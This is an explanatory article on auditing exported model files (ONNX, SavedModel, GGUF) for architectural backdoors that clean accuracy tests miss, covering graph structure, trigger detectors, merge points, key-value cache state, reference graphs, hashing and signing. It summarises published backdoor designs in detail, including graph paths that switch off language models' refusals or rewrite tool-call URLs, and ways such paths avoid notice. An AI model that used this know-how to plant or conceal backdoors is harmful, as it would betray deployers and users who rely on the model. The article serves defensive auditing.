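# Auditing exported model files for backdoors that clean accuracy tests miss

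## What an exported model contains and why clean accuracy cannot clear it

An exported model is a machine-learning model saved for deployment in a form that another program can run without its training code. The file usually contains the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the computational graph, which describes the operations that turn the model's input into its output and how data passes between them.

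A company may download an exported model from a public hub, adjust it to its own data and install it in a camera or a phone without anyone inspecting the file. Someone who handled the file earlier, or the code behind it, could have edited the graph so that the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then gives an answer that person chose. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the pattern its trigger.

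Most users check a model by running it on labelled examples and counting the right answers. Examples without the trigger are clean inputs, and the score on them is the clean accuracy. A model with a backdoor can match the original's clean accuracy exactly, so an auditor has to examine the graph under audit (the candidate graph), compare it with a trusted graph (the reference graph), and test how the model responds to inputs chosen to expose a backdoor.

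There is little evidence that anyone has used a graph backdoor against a real target. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, reports that a commercial scanner had flagged backdoor-like structures in publicly available models, but that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. Nearly everything known about these backdoors comes from models that researchers altered themselves.

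### From training code to file

During training, a model is a program, normally written in Python with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Export turns that program into a fixed record of operations. TensorFlow does this by tracing, which means running the Python function and recording its operations. According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, the export keeps the recorded graph and drops the Python, so the model can run without the original code.

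ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for exported models, and the programs that execute them are called runtimes. The introduction published by ONNX uses the linear regression y = xa + c as an example. Its graph needs two operators, each a single operation such as a multiplication or a comparison. MatMul multiplies the input x by the coefficients a to produce an intermediate result r, and Add adds the constant c to r to produce the output y. An image classifier has the same form but many more operators, most of them convolutions, additions and simple nonlinear functions.

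In the ONNX specification, each use of an operator is a node. A node lists the operator to call, the names of the values it reads and the names of the values it writes. Only these names define the graph's edges, so an Add node follows a MatMul node if it reads a value that the MatMul node writes. The weights, called initializers in ONNX, are also named values, and nodes read them like any other input. Fixed settings, such as the step size of a convolution, are stored in the node as attributes.

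Some of these rules help an auditor. Each value name is defined only once, with narrow exceptions, and the graph may not contain a cycle, so an auditor can start at the model's output and trace back to everything that could influence it. An ONNX model built for inference also keeps no memory between runs, so unless the graph contains a random-number operator, the same input should give the same output every time.

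Node names in an ONNX file are optional and serve only for diagnostics, so a reassuring name doesn't prove that a node is harmless. The format also includes loops and an If operator, which runs one of two nested graphs depending on a condition. ONNX's documentation advises against these operators where a model can do without them, because they are usually slow, but they are legitimate, and finding one doesn't prove tampering. Model authors can also define their own functions and custom operators, so an auditor who meets an unfamiliar operator has to find out what code runs behind its name. Large weights may be stored in a separate file, for which the specification allows but does not require a checksum.

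### Formats with a graph and formats without one

The format determines whether a model file can hold a graph backdoor. ONNX files can, and so can TensorFlow's SavedModel, a directory that stores the program in one file and the weights in a subdirectory. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models, has its own format that also separates the two. Its documentation describes an .xml file that lists the layers and their connections, and a .bin file that holds the weights.

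Apple's Core ML format has two model types. Core ML Tools' *Comparing ML Programs and Neural Networks* explains that the "neural network" type is stored in a single file, while the "ML program" type stores its weights separately from its architecture. Apple's *Updating a Model File to a Model Package* lists this separation among the advantages of the package format. However, someone can replace the file that describes the graph without changing the weights file, so a matching checksum on the weights doesn't show an auditor that the graph is unchanged.

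A safetensors file, by contrast, contains no operators. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* describes a header that gives each block of numbers a name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The graph comes from whatever code loads the weights, usually a Python model definition. GGUF, a format for running models with the ggml library, is similar in this respect. Its metadata names an architecture, such as "llama", and the program that loads the file supplies the corresponding operations. ggml's *gguf.md* mentions storing a computational graph in the file only as a future extension. With either format, an auditor who wants to check the graph has to inspect the loading code.

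The word "safe" causes some confusion here because a file can be safe to load and still hold a graph designed to give wrong answers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the safetensors format as having no executable content, so loading a file cannot run arbitrary code on the user's machine. This addresses a real weakness in Python's older pickle format, but it does not protect against backdoors in the model itself.

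### Data, weights and graph

Childress and colleagues sort backdoors by where the attacker intervenes. In data poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that carry the trigger and, often, a false label, and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the standard example. In a weight backdoor, the attacker changes the model's parameters by editing them or by further training with a malicious aim. An architectural backdoor is in the graph's structure, not its learned weights.

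The distinction between poisoned data and edited weights matters less to someone holding the exported file than to someone who controls the training, because both leave unusual weights in an ordinary graph. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) groups the two together and classifies the work of Gu and colleagues under "parameter-based" backdoors. Comparing graphs will not detect these backdoors.

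Architectural backdoors are the newer idea. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced them and showed that they can survive retraining from scratch. That early design responded to only one kind of pattern, did not always fire, and slightly reduced the model's accuracy. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed those limits with detectors that respond to a trigger of the attacker's choice and contain no trainable weights for retraining to change.

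Langford and colleagues also trained altered and unaltered models from the same random seed, with every source of randomness in the computation switched off. The finished weights were identical bit for bit, so comparing them could not reveal the alteration.

### Why no clean test set can separate the two models

Write f(x) for the original model's output on an input x, and t for the output that the attacker wants. Let d(x) be a detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The altered model then computes

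g(x) = (1 − d(x)) f(x) + d(x) t

On a triggered input, d(x) = 1, so the first term vanishes and g(x) = t, whatever the original model would have output. On a clean input, d(x) = 0, so the second term vanishes and g(x) = f(x).

That last equality is exact and holds for each clean input separately. The two models therefore give the same output on every item in any clean test set, so they get the same items right and the same items wrong. Their accuracy is identical, and so is any other score that depends only on outputs, such as the error rate for each class or how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only makes an existing difference easier to detect. A one-point gap in accuracy is hard to detect with a hundred images and obvious with a hundred thousand, but these two models have no gap on clean inputs.

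The argument assumes that the test inputs are clean and that the detector is perfect. If a trigger is common enough to turn up in ordinary data by accident, the test set may contain it, though for a specific pattern the odds are tiny. A perfect detector, in Langford and colleagues' terms, gives the positive value on every triggered input and the negative value on every other input. Their formula is a special case of the one above with t set to zero, so the output is blank whenever the trigger appears.

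Suppose the detector gives a small value e on a clean input where it should give 0. The output then moves from the original model's output f(x) toward the attacker's target t by e(t − f(x)). If the original model scores two classes at 0.70 and 0.30, the attacker wants 0 and 1, and e is 0.01, the scores become 0.693 and 0.307. Accuracy counts only the chosen class, which has not changed. An auditor who compared raw outputs with a reference model's would see the shift, but one who compared accuracy figures would see it only if enough borderline inputs changed class.

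An auditor can look beyond the model's outputs and inspect its graph. The trigger detector and the attacker's chosen output still have to exist there as operators and constants, typically as an extra path that rejoins the main one.

### A camera that stops seeing people

*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, August 2025) presents a small worked example. Ring and Divyanshu wrote it for HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a scanner for this kind of tampering, and the post ends by recommending the scanner. The results table is still useful because the model is simple and the table includes an unaltered baseline.

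The model decides whether a picture from a hypothetical security camera shows a person. Ring and Divyanshu used a small image network for the Visual Wake Words dataset and exported it from PyTorch to ONNX, producing a graph with a single path from input to output. They then altered the model definition so that a trigger in the image forces the answer "no person", and exported that version too. The backdoor remained intact after export. For comparison, they also made a poisoned version by training the original further on data in which 30% of the "person" images carried the trigger and a false label.

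| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacker's answer on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph altered | 76.77% | 100% |
| Poisoned by further training | 67.39% | 73.82% |

Clean accuracy is the same to two decimal places before and after the graph edit, as the algebra requires. The poisoned version lost more than nine points, and an ordinary acceptance test would probably have caught it. But the poisoning was crude, so the comparison overstates the graph method's advantage. When Langford and colleagues applied BadNets to AlexNet, an older image classifier, the best run scored 81.2% on clean inputs, compared with 81.4% for the unaltered network, so a good clean score does not rule out a backdoor in the weights either.

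The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. The model in the first row has no backdoor but still scores 36.16%. It has only two answers to choose from, and it is wrong on almost a quarter of clean images. Some of the triggered pictures will get "no person" because the model misses people, and some may get it because nobody is there. Ring and Divyanshu describe the pictures only as randomly selected, so the split between the two is unclear. Measured from the 36.16% baseline, the graph edit adds 63.84 points to reach 100%, and the poisoning adds 37.66 points to reach 73.82%.

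Without that baseline, an auditor who pastes a suspected trigger onto test images and gets "no person" on a third of them might report a backdoor in a clean model. The auditor could just as easily see a backdoor that is already gone. After more training on clean data, the poisoned model's rate fell to 35.68%, which Ring and Divyanshu describe as more than halved, but which is also slightly below the untouched model's rate.

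A trigger can also lower accuracy by covering part of the image. In the AlexNet experiment, the unaltered network's accuracy fell from 81.4% on clean images to 77.8% on triggered ones. With an architectural backdoor, accuracy on triggered images fell to 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The backdoor therefore accounts for the drop from 77.8% to 10.0%. Langford and colleagues trained each model 50 times and reported the best run, so these figures show what an attack can achieve rather than its average result.

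### The same result on a stronger model

A camera model that is right three times in four is a weak test case, but a backdoor can also leave a more accurate model's accuracy unchanged. Langford and colleagues trained ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and reached 92.96% accuracy. They then loaded the same weights into altered versions of the network. With a perfect trigger detector, the accuracy stayed at 92.96%.

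They also tried nine versions with imperfect detectors, which slightly disturb the model on clean inputs. Eight scored within a tenth of a percentage point of the original, some slightly above it. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a tenth of a point is ten images, well within the variation expected by chance between two honest training runs. The ninth fell to 90.76%, a real loss of 2.2 points, but a user could recognize the loss only by knowing that the figure should have been 92.96%. Langford and colleagues similarly remark that a user is unlikely to notice the effect of training with imperfect detectors without already having a trained version of the same model.

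## What a hidden conditional path looks like in a graph

A hidden path needs a detector that responds to the trigger, a route that carries the detector's signal, and a merge point where the signal changes the model's result. Langford and colleagues argue that every working architectural backdoor has these three parts. Each part leaves operators or edges in the exported graph, but many models without backdoors contain very similar ones.

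In the first published design, Bober-Irizar and colleagues started from AlexNet, which passes an image through a stack of convolutions, a pooling layer that brings the result to a fixed size, and a few fully connected layers. They added an edge that runs from the input image to the pooling layer and skips every convolution. The detector sits on that edge, and an addition joins its output to the main path. An auditor who knows AlexNet would expect the image to feed only the first convolution.

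### Where the detector can read

Bober-Irizar and colleagues attached their detector to the raw image because they wanted the backdoor to survive retraining. After an image passes through several layers of unknown weights, nobody can predict what the trigger will look like. Langford and colleagues generalize this into a rule that the detector must read a "semantically meaningful representation", a form of the data from which someone can work out properties of the original input without knowing the weights. The raw input, the model's final output and the output of a frozen feature extractor all qualify. In most networks only a few operators touch any of these, so Langford and colleagues advise defenders to trace the data from there.

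That advice assumes an attacker who doesn't know the final weights. An exported file contains them, so someone who edits the file can run the model and see how the trigger changes any intermediate value. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes a trigger detector that reads such values from the first attention layer of a language model. The advice is a good guide to where to look first, but following it can't rule out a backdoor in the middle of the graph.

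The trigger detector can also sit near the graph's output. In *ShadowLogic*, a post for the scanner vendor HiddenLayer, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) altered YOLO, a widely used object detection model, so that it stops reporting people whenever a person and a cup appear in the same scene. The trigger detector reads YOLO's own class scores, so no extra edge leaves the input image.

### The twelve types

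Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors by how the detector works, how the signal travels and what the attacker wants.

Some trigger detectors compare the data with a pattern saved in the file, so an auditor may find a stored array that no ordinary layer uses. Others use only operators and appear as a run of pooling, slicing or activation operators with no learned weights among them. Models without backdoors can have similar features. Some text models compare each token (a number standing for a word or part of a word) with the stored number of the padding token, and some published activation functions, such as Mish, export as several weightless operators in a row.

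The signal can take three kinds of path:

- On a separate path, the detector reads the data at one point and the signal changes it at a later point, bypassing the layers between. The graph shows a long edge around part of the model.
- On a shared path, the detector reads a set of values and the backdoor changes those same values, which the ordinary layers then carry forward. There is no long detour to find, only a few extra operators in line with the rest.
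- On an interleaved path, the signal leaves and rejoins the main path repeatedly, and a later detector responds to the change that an earlier one made. The graph shows several short detours, and none of them changes the answer by itself.

Langford and colleagues consider the compiled graph one of the most readable places to look for separate and interleaved paths, but they don't make the same claim for shared paths.

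The effect is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack on a classifier has to treat one class differently from the others, so an auditor may find a stored class number near the output, or a constant vector with one large entry. An untargeted attack can corrupt all the internal values in the same way, but its wrong answers don't have to look random. After Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained an altered network to recognize celebrities, the trigger made it label every face as Will Smith, a class nobody had selected.

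Two kinds of detection, three paths and two effects make twelve types. Langford and colleagues built all twelve into ResNet18, the small image classifier of their accuracy tests. Each had a 100% attack success rate and cost no clean accuracy, but each made the model slower:

| Detection | Path | Extra runtime, targeted | Extra runtime, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Shared | 11,380% | 3.5% |
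| Operators | Separate | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Operators | Interleaved | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Constants | Shared | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Constants | Separate | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Constants | Interleaved | 6.2% | 6.4% |

The smallest increase is 3.5%. Langford and colleagues give the median as 5.4%, but the median of the twelve values above is 5.7%. The outlier takes about 115 times as long as the unaltered model and uses an exceptional amount of memory, so nobody would deploy it without noticing. The interleaved types are slower than the separate ones, presumably because they need several detectors.

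Only someone who can time a trusted copy on the same hardware and settings would notice a 5% increase in running time. The percentage also shrinks as the host model grows, because a detector of fixed size is a smaller share of the work. In *ShadowLogic*, a HiddenLayer paper with the same short title as the earlier post, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) gave two language models a path that switches off their refusals. Running time rose by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds on 400. File size is no better a clue. In the within-batch work, two attacks together added 19 operators to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

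The classification also has gaps. Langford and colleagues regard every architectural backdoor as classifiable, but the within-batch researchers say theirs, which moves data between users whose requests share a batch, falls outside the categories. Childress and colleagues present a different list of twelve, which they credit to Langford and colleagues but which sorts backdoors mostly by how the attacker inserted them, for example through a compiler or an automated architecture search. An audit report that refers to one of "the twelve types" should cite the list it uses.

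### Five ways to rejoin the main path

Whatever route the signal takes, it must merge with the model's own values somewhere. Suppose the main path produces the scores (2, 5, 1) for three classes, so the second class wins, but the attacker wants the first to win. The table shows five merge points with the branch dormant and then active.

| Merge point | Branch dormant | Branch active |
|---|---|---|
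| Addition | (2, 5, 1) + (0, 0, 0) = (2, 5, 1) | (2, 5, 1) + (9, 0, 0) = (11, 5, 1) |
| Multiplication | (2, 5, 1) × (1, 1, 1) = (2, 5, 1) | (2, 5, 1) × (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0) |
| Element-wise selection | Condition (no, no, no) keeps (2, 5, 1) | Condition (yes, yes, yes) takes (9, 0, 0) |
| Explicit conditional | False: return (2, 5, 1) | True: return (9, 0, 0) |
| Concatenation, then an index | Row 0 of [(2, 5, 1), (9, 0, 0)] is (2, 5, 1) | Row 1 is (9, 0, 0) |

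When the backdoor is dormant, every merge point leaves the original scores exactly unchanged. The merge points differ when an imperfect detector gives a faint signal, such as 0.01, on a clean input. Addition then changes the scores to (2.09, 5, 1), and multiplication to (1.98, 4.95, 0.99). The other three make an all-or-nothing choice, so the signal doesn't affect the scores until it crosses the threshold.

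An addition that joins a hidden branch to the main path can look like a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. ResNets and transformers contain many skip connections, and Childress and colleagues point out that automated architecture search tends to produce designs with even more, which makes an extra addition harder to notice. An ordinary skip connection adds something on almost every input, whereas a dormant branch adds zero until it is triggered. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest searching automatically for components whose outputs always stay within the same constant limits.

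*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a merge of this kind in models that take images and text together. When a chosen word appears in the prompt, the altered model adds a stored vector to the residual stream, the running set of values to which each transformer layer adds its result. Without that word, the detector's value is at most about 2 × 10⁻²². This isn't exactly zero, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it away when adding it to a number of normal size, so comparing outputs on clean inputs would show no difference.

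Human readers also had trouble finding it. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered model code for two systems. Nobody raised a security concern at first. After a warning that a backdoor might be present and a general description of how it would work, one of the 14 found the mechanism in one of the two systems, while several others marked harmless operations as suspicious. The result suggests that readers can easily miss a single extra addition, but it doesn't give a detection rate for people who examine exported graphs with proper tools, because the participants read Python code and had only five minutes for the second search.

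**Multiplication.** Langford and colleagues' blank-output formula uses this merge. Mixture-of-experts models use it legitimately. For each token, a small router scores a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and keeps only a few, and the model multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight. An expert that the router never selects during testing looks dormant, just as a hidden branch does. But experts normally have learned weights and the same structure as their neighbors, so a branch with no weights and no siblings is unlikely to be an expert.

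Input rescaling also multiplies data by unexplained numbers. Some image models split the raw picture into its red, green and blue channels, multiply and shift each by constants hard-coded right next to the input, and join them again. This was the second most common false alarm in the user study by Langford and colleagues. An auditor has good reason to dismiss it when the graph shows that the rescaled image goes into the first layer, no part of it bypasses the model, and every picture gets the same arithmetic.

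**Element-wise selection.** ONNX's Where operator uses a condition to pick each element from one of two arrays. Attention masks often use it. When a language model processes a token, it must not draw on later tokens, so the mask replaces their scores with a very large negative number, which gives them no weight. If the scores are (2, 5, 1) and the third token comes later, the result is (2, 5, −10000). Some exporters write the mask as an addition instead, with zeros for the permitted tokens, which resembles the first merge in the table. The condition behind an attention mask normally depends on token positions and padding, so the auditor needs an explanation if it depends on which words the user typed.

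An explicit conditional uses the If operator, which keeps its branches in nested graphs, so an auditor who lists only the top-level operators will miss what those branches contain. The operator also makes a backdoor harder to detect from runtime, because the program runs only the chosen branch. On a clean input, that branch may just pass the value through, leaving the detector as the main source of extra runtime. Some exported language models have a legitimate If operator that separates the first run, when there are no earlier results to reuse, from later runs.

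The absence of an If operator doesn't prove that a model is clean either. Schulz and colleagues say in their introduction that they replaced the conditional with a matrix multiplication so that it would not stand out, but their method section puts the added arithmetic inside If nodes. A search for If operators would find only the version in the method section.

### Why concatenation deserves attention

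Concatenation joins arrays without discarding anything, so it can't hide a substitution by itself. A later operator makes the substitution by keeping one part and dropping the rest. Wickens and colleagues used this merge in Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. The altered graph joins the model's own next-token scores to the attacker's version, then uses the detector's signal, converted to 0 or 1, as the index that selects one of them.

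In an object detector, a hidden conditional path would sit among operators that look just like its own. YOLO has three outputs, for small, medium and large objects. Wickens and colleagues found that just before each output, the graph concatenates the results of two convolutions, one containing the class scores and the other the bounding boxes. An auditor therefore expects to see concatenations at the end of the graph, fed by branches that carry different kinds of data.

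Take one box with the coordinates (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and scores of 0.9 for "person" and 0.8 for "cup". The normal concatenation gives six numbers:

(0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8)

Now suppose an extra connection appends a second pair of scores, 0 and 0.8, making eight numbers. If a later index keeps the first six, the output is unchanged. If it keeps the four coordinates and the last two scores, the output no longer shows a person. The extra connection is one more input to an existing operator, and the output has six numbers in both cases, so a check of its shape would pass.

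In their actual YOLO backdoor, Wickens and colleagues tapped the class scores before each concatenation and used an explicit conditional. The example instead combines the Phi-3 merge with YOLO's ordinary layout. It still shows what an auditor can check at such a point: how many inputs the concatenation has, what each one carries, and whether a later index is fixed or depends on the data. A data-dependent index isn't proof of a backdoor either, since some exported detectors include a final step that keeps only the best boxes and computes its indices from the scores. Langford and colleagues show the graph of an unaltered YOLOv5, a version of the same detector, and say that its lower part looks a lot like a backdoor.

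### State in the key-value cache

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and runs the whole graph for each token. To avoid reprocessing the entire conversation on every run, it uses a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results (keys and values) that its attention layers need from earlier tokens. The graph doesn't keep this cache between runs, so it outputs the updated cache, and the surrounding program passes it back as an input on the next run.

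The trigger phrase is normally in the input only on the first run, when the model reads the prompt. From the second run on, the input is usually just the latest token, so a hidden path that checks only the input would stop detecting the trigger after the first token of the answer. A backdoor meant to control a whole sentence therefore needs a record that the trigger appeared, and the cache is the only thing that standard generation software already carries from run to run.

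The published designs use the cache in two ways. The detector in the within-batch work only reads it. The keys for the start of the prompt stay there throughout the answer, so the detector finds the trigger again on every run. In the designs by Wickens and colleagues, and later Schulz and colleagues, the graph also writes to the cache. Once the trigger has appeared, the graph places a marker there and checks for it on later runs. The backdoor in *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026), another HiddenLayer post, changes web addresses when Phi-4, a later Microsoft model, calls an outside tool. It uses a few cache positions to record whether the model is inside a tool call, whether the backdoor is active and which token comes next. Its trigger is a pattern in the model's own output, so the user's prompt need not contain anything unusual.

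Graphs without backdoors routinely read and write the key-value cache. Many append new keys and values by concatenation. Others reserve a fixed-size block and write each token's entry at its position, and models with a limited attention window also remove old entries. In all these designs, the attention layer computes the values written, and the token's position determines where they go. A graph that writes a constant to the same few positions on every run, or sends a slice of the cache to a comparison instead of to attention, fits none of these designs.

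A backward trace from the next-token scores may never reach an operator that only writes to the cache, because the operator's effect comes one run later. The trace also has to start from every cache output, and each cache input needs the same scrutiny as the prompt. Cache values can also reveal a hidden path when the generated text does not. Divyanshu's backdoor updates its flags before it activates, so the backdoored model's cache may differ from a reference model's even when both models generate the same text.

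## Choosing what to audit and obtaining a trusted reference

An auditor who compares two graphs can find only the differences between them, so the choice of files largely determines what the audit can find.

### Where a graph can change

A graph starts as architecture code, usually a Python model definition. Anyone who can edit that code can add a path that every later export will contain. Training normally changes only the weights, though it also runs a lot of code that the model's owner did not write. The exporter writes the graph to a file and may merge or drop operators. An optimizer can rewrite the exported graph to make it run faster. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits and often adds operators that convert between number formats. A compiler may translate the result into code for a particular chip, which can introduce behavior that the exported graph doesn't show. Somebody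 also uploads the file to a hub or a company registry, where anyone with write access can replace it.

Childress and colleagues identify architecture code, the automated search that sometimes designs the architecture, export tools and compilers as places where an attacker could insert a backdoor. Tools that nobody has tampered with also make changes at these stages, and some of those changes are caused by bugs. Louloudakis and Rajan, cited by Schulz and colleagues, tested the ONNX Optimizer, which simplifies exported graphs, on more than 500 models. About 9.2% of the optimizations caused a crash or produced an invalid model, and accuracy changed in nearly 30% of the classification networks.

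Comparing two model files checks only the steps they don't share. Suppose a publisher exports a model, optimizes it, quantizes it and uploads all three versions. An auditor who compares the quantized file with the optimized one checks the quantization and little else. If someone had tampered with the exporter, all three files would contain the extra branch, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

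The auditor could instead export the model again from the architecture code, on a separate machine. Comparing that export with the quantized file can reveal a backdoor added during the publisher's export, optimization, quantization or upload. It would still miss a backdoor in the architecture code, because both graphs come from that code.

### The file that will run

The candidate should be the file that the product will load, after every conversion. An auditor can easily pick the wrong file, because publishers often release a model in full precision while users run a smaller version that somebody else made. Auditing the full-precision file cannot detect anything added during the later conversion.

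Before starting, the auditor should compute a cryptographic hash of every file in the candidate. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value. The hash of an .onnx file doesn't cover weights stored in a separate file, so that file needs its own hash. The audit's findings apply only to files with those hashes. If an engineer optimizes or quantizes the model after the audit, the output is a new candidate.

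### Ranking the possible references

From strongest to weakest, an auditor may have:

1. A fresh export from reviewed source code and known weights, made on a clean machine. A match covers everything that happened to the candidate from export onward. It leaves open whether the source, the weights or the export tool already contained a backdoor.
2. The publisher's signed release. A match shows that the candidate is what the publisher signed, but leaves everything before the signature unproven, including the publisher's own export.
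3. An earlier deployed version. The comparison shows what has changed since then. Years of normal operation don't prove that the old version was clean, since nobody may have supplied the trigger.
4. A published description of the architecture, such as the paper that introduced it. The auditor can check for the expected layers and connections, but such descriptions omit many details that an exporter has to fill in, and they usually come without weights.
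5. No reference. The auditor can only inspect the graph and test the model, and should report that no comparison took place.

This order assumes that the reference is independent of anyone who might have altered the candidate. A fresh export shouldn't rank first if its source code came from the same repository as the candidate, since one person could have changed both. If the backdoor is in the architecture code, the reference and the candidate both contain it, and their outputs match on every input, including inputs with the trigger. Neither a graph comparison nor a differential test can then detect the backdoor.

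Reviewing the source should prevent this, but reviewers can easily miss a backdoor, as most of the practitioners tested by Briglia and colleagues did. It is safer to take the architecture code from a separately maintained library, or write it from the published description, and then load the candidate's weights into it. The reference graph is then independent of the candidate's. The two models still share weights, so a backdoor in the weights would appear in both.

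### Repeating someone else's conversion

Independent rebuilding is an established check for ordinary software. In continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a Linux distribution, are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt in a different environment. Models are much further from that standard. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained a usable file. None disclosed everything the paper's protocol needed to reproduce the file, and all omitted the compiler and processor type. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data appeared to be available.

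Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the model's web page, they reproduced one. The page omitted the number format of each block of weights and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. With both details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor.

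An auditor who wants to repeat a quantization also needs the publisher's own calibration file, which contains the statistics the quantizer uses to determine which weights matter most. For one model, Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text the publisher had used and released, and none of the 186 entries matched the published ones bit for bit. The differences were tiny, with a median of about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

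GGUF files contain no graph, so these results concern weights. The same difficulty arises with ONNX, because exporting or optimizing a model with a different tool version or setting can change the file without any tampering. The auditor should ask for the publisher's tool versions and settings, and expect some harmless differences if nobody recorded them.

### Hashes at three levels

A whole-file hash covers every byte. A weights-only hash covers the stored numbers but not the operators that use them. A normalized graph hash covers the operators, their settings and their connections, but leaves out details that don't affect the computation, such as node names.

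The linear regression y = xa + c shows how they differ. Let a = 2 and c = 1, so the model computes 2x + 1. Someone could edit the graph by inserting an operator that adds x to the result, giving 2x + 1 + x. Someone else could edit the weights by changing a to 3, giving 3x + 1. The two altered models compute the same function, but they change different hashes:

| Change | Whole file | Weights only | Normalized graph |
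|---|---|---|---|
| Graph edit (extra addition of x) | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Weight edit (a becomes 3) | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Re-export of the original model | Usually changes | Same if the exporter copies the weights unchanged | Same if only names, order or metadata differ |

Liu and Tsai came across the re-export case when they converted a language model from its original weights. The converter version the publisher had named reproduced the published full-precision file exactly. A newer version produced the same weights but different metadata, which is enough to change the whole-file hash.

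Re-exporting a model can change its weights. Some exporters fold a normalization layer into the convolution before it, which changes both the weights and the graph. Quantizing again can also change the weights. When Liu and Tsai quantized one file into four formats on two kinds of processor, three of the four formats differed between the machines, but only in the weights. The cause was the rounding setting again, and all four formats matched once they fixed it. A mismatch in the weights hash is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering.

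*TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that a remote provider ran the promised model, hashes the model's weights and graph separately. For each block of weights, it hashes the numbers together with their type, shape and memory layout. For each operator, it hashes the name, the operation, the settings and the inputs, so the connections between operators are included. It then combines each set of hashes in a Merkle tree, joining them in pairs until one value remains. Changing any weight or operator changes the final value for its set.

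TAO's graph hash includes operator names, so renaming a node changes it. This is fine when everyone works from one stored graph, but it would cause false alarms when comparing exports from different tools. Schulz and colleagues recommend a hash that should change whenever the order of the operators changes, which has the same problem because ONNX allows two operators that don't depend on each other to appear in either order. A normalized hash has to put such operators in a standard order first, which takes some of the same work as matching two graphs.

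The weights hash and the graph hash can both miss constants. ONNX can store an array as an initializer, alongside the weights, or inside a Constant operator. A hash over the initializers alone omits the values in Constant operators, and so does a graph hash that records only operator types and connections. An auditor should check that every stored number is included in at least one of the hashes.

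### Whether checksums work against graph edits

Schulz and colleagues write that "traditional model checksums" are ineffective against their backdoor because it changes the graph and leaves the learned parameters alone. This is true for a checksum of the weights, as the regression example shows, but not for a checksum of the whole file, since editing the graph changes the bytes that store it. Their own first recommendation is to hash or sign the full graph definition.

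A whole-file hash helps only if the auditor has a trusted value to compare it with. GitHub's security advisory *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* (2026) describes how ONNX's own download function compared each model's SHA-256 hash with a list kept in the same repository as the model. An attacker who controlled the repository could replace both the model and its listed hash, and the check would still pass. A separate setting turned off the warning about untrusted repositories. ONNX's maintainers addressed the problem by removing the download feature in version 1.21.0.

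*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories with a single command, performs no automated integrity checks.

The trusted value has to come from a source the attacker can't alter, such as the auditor's own records or a signed statement from the publisher. Schulz and colleagues also propose a public registry of graph hashes for verified releases, and automated graph comparisons whenever a company redeploys a model. If nobody had inspected a graph before registering it, a match would show only that the candidate is the registered version, not that it is free of backdoors.

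### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets someone distribute a trusted hash without a secure channel. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main open format for signing models, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

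The signing tool hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file. To verify it, a user checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with the manifest. The format treats models as ordinary files, so it works for an ONNX graph without support from ONNX. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses an ONNX model as its worked example. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

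A signer can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, an open-source system that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records the signing in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub Kaggle used Sigstore to sign models automatically during upload, in the uploader's name. Such a signature shows which account uploaded the file, but an attacker can also sign a model under their own account, so the auditor has to decide in advance whose signature to accept.

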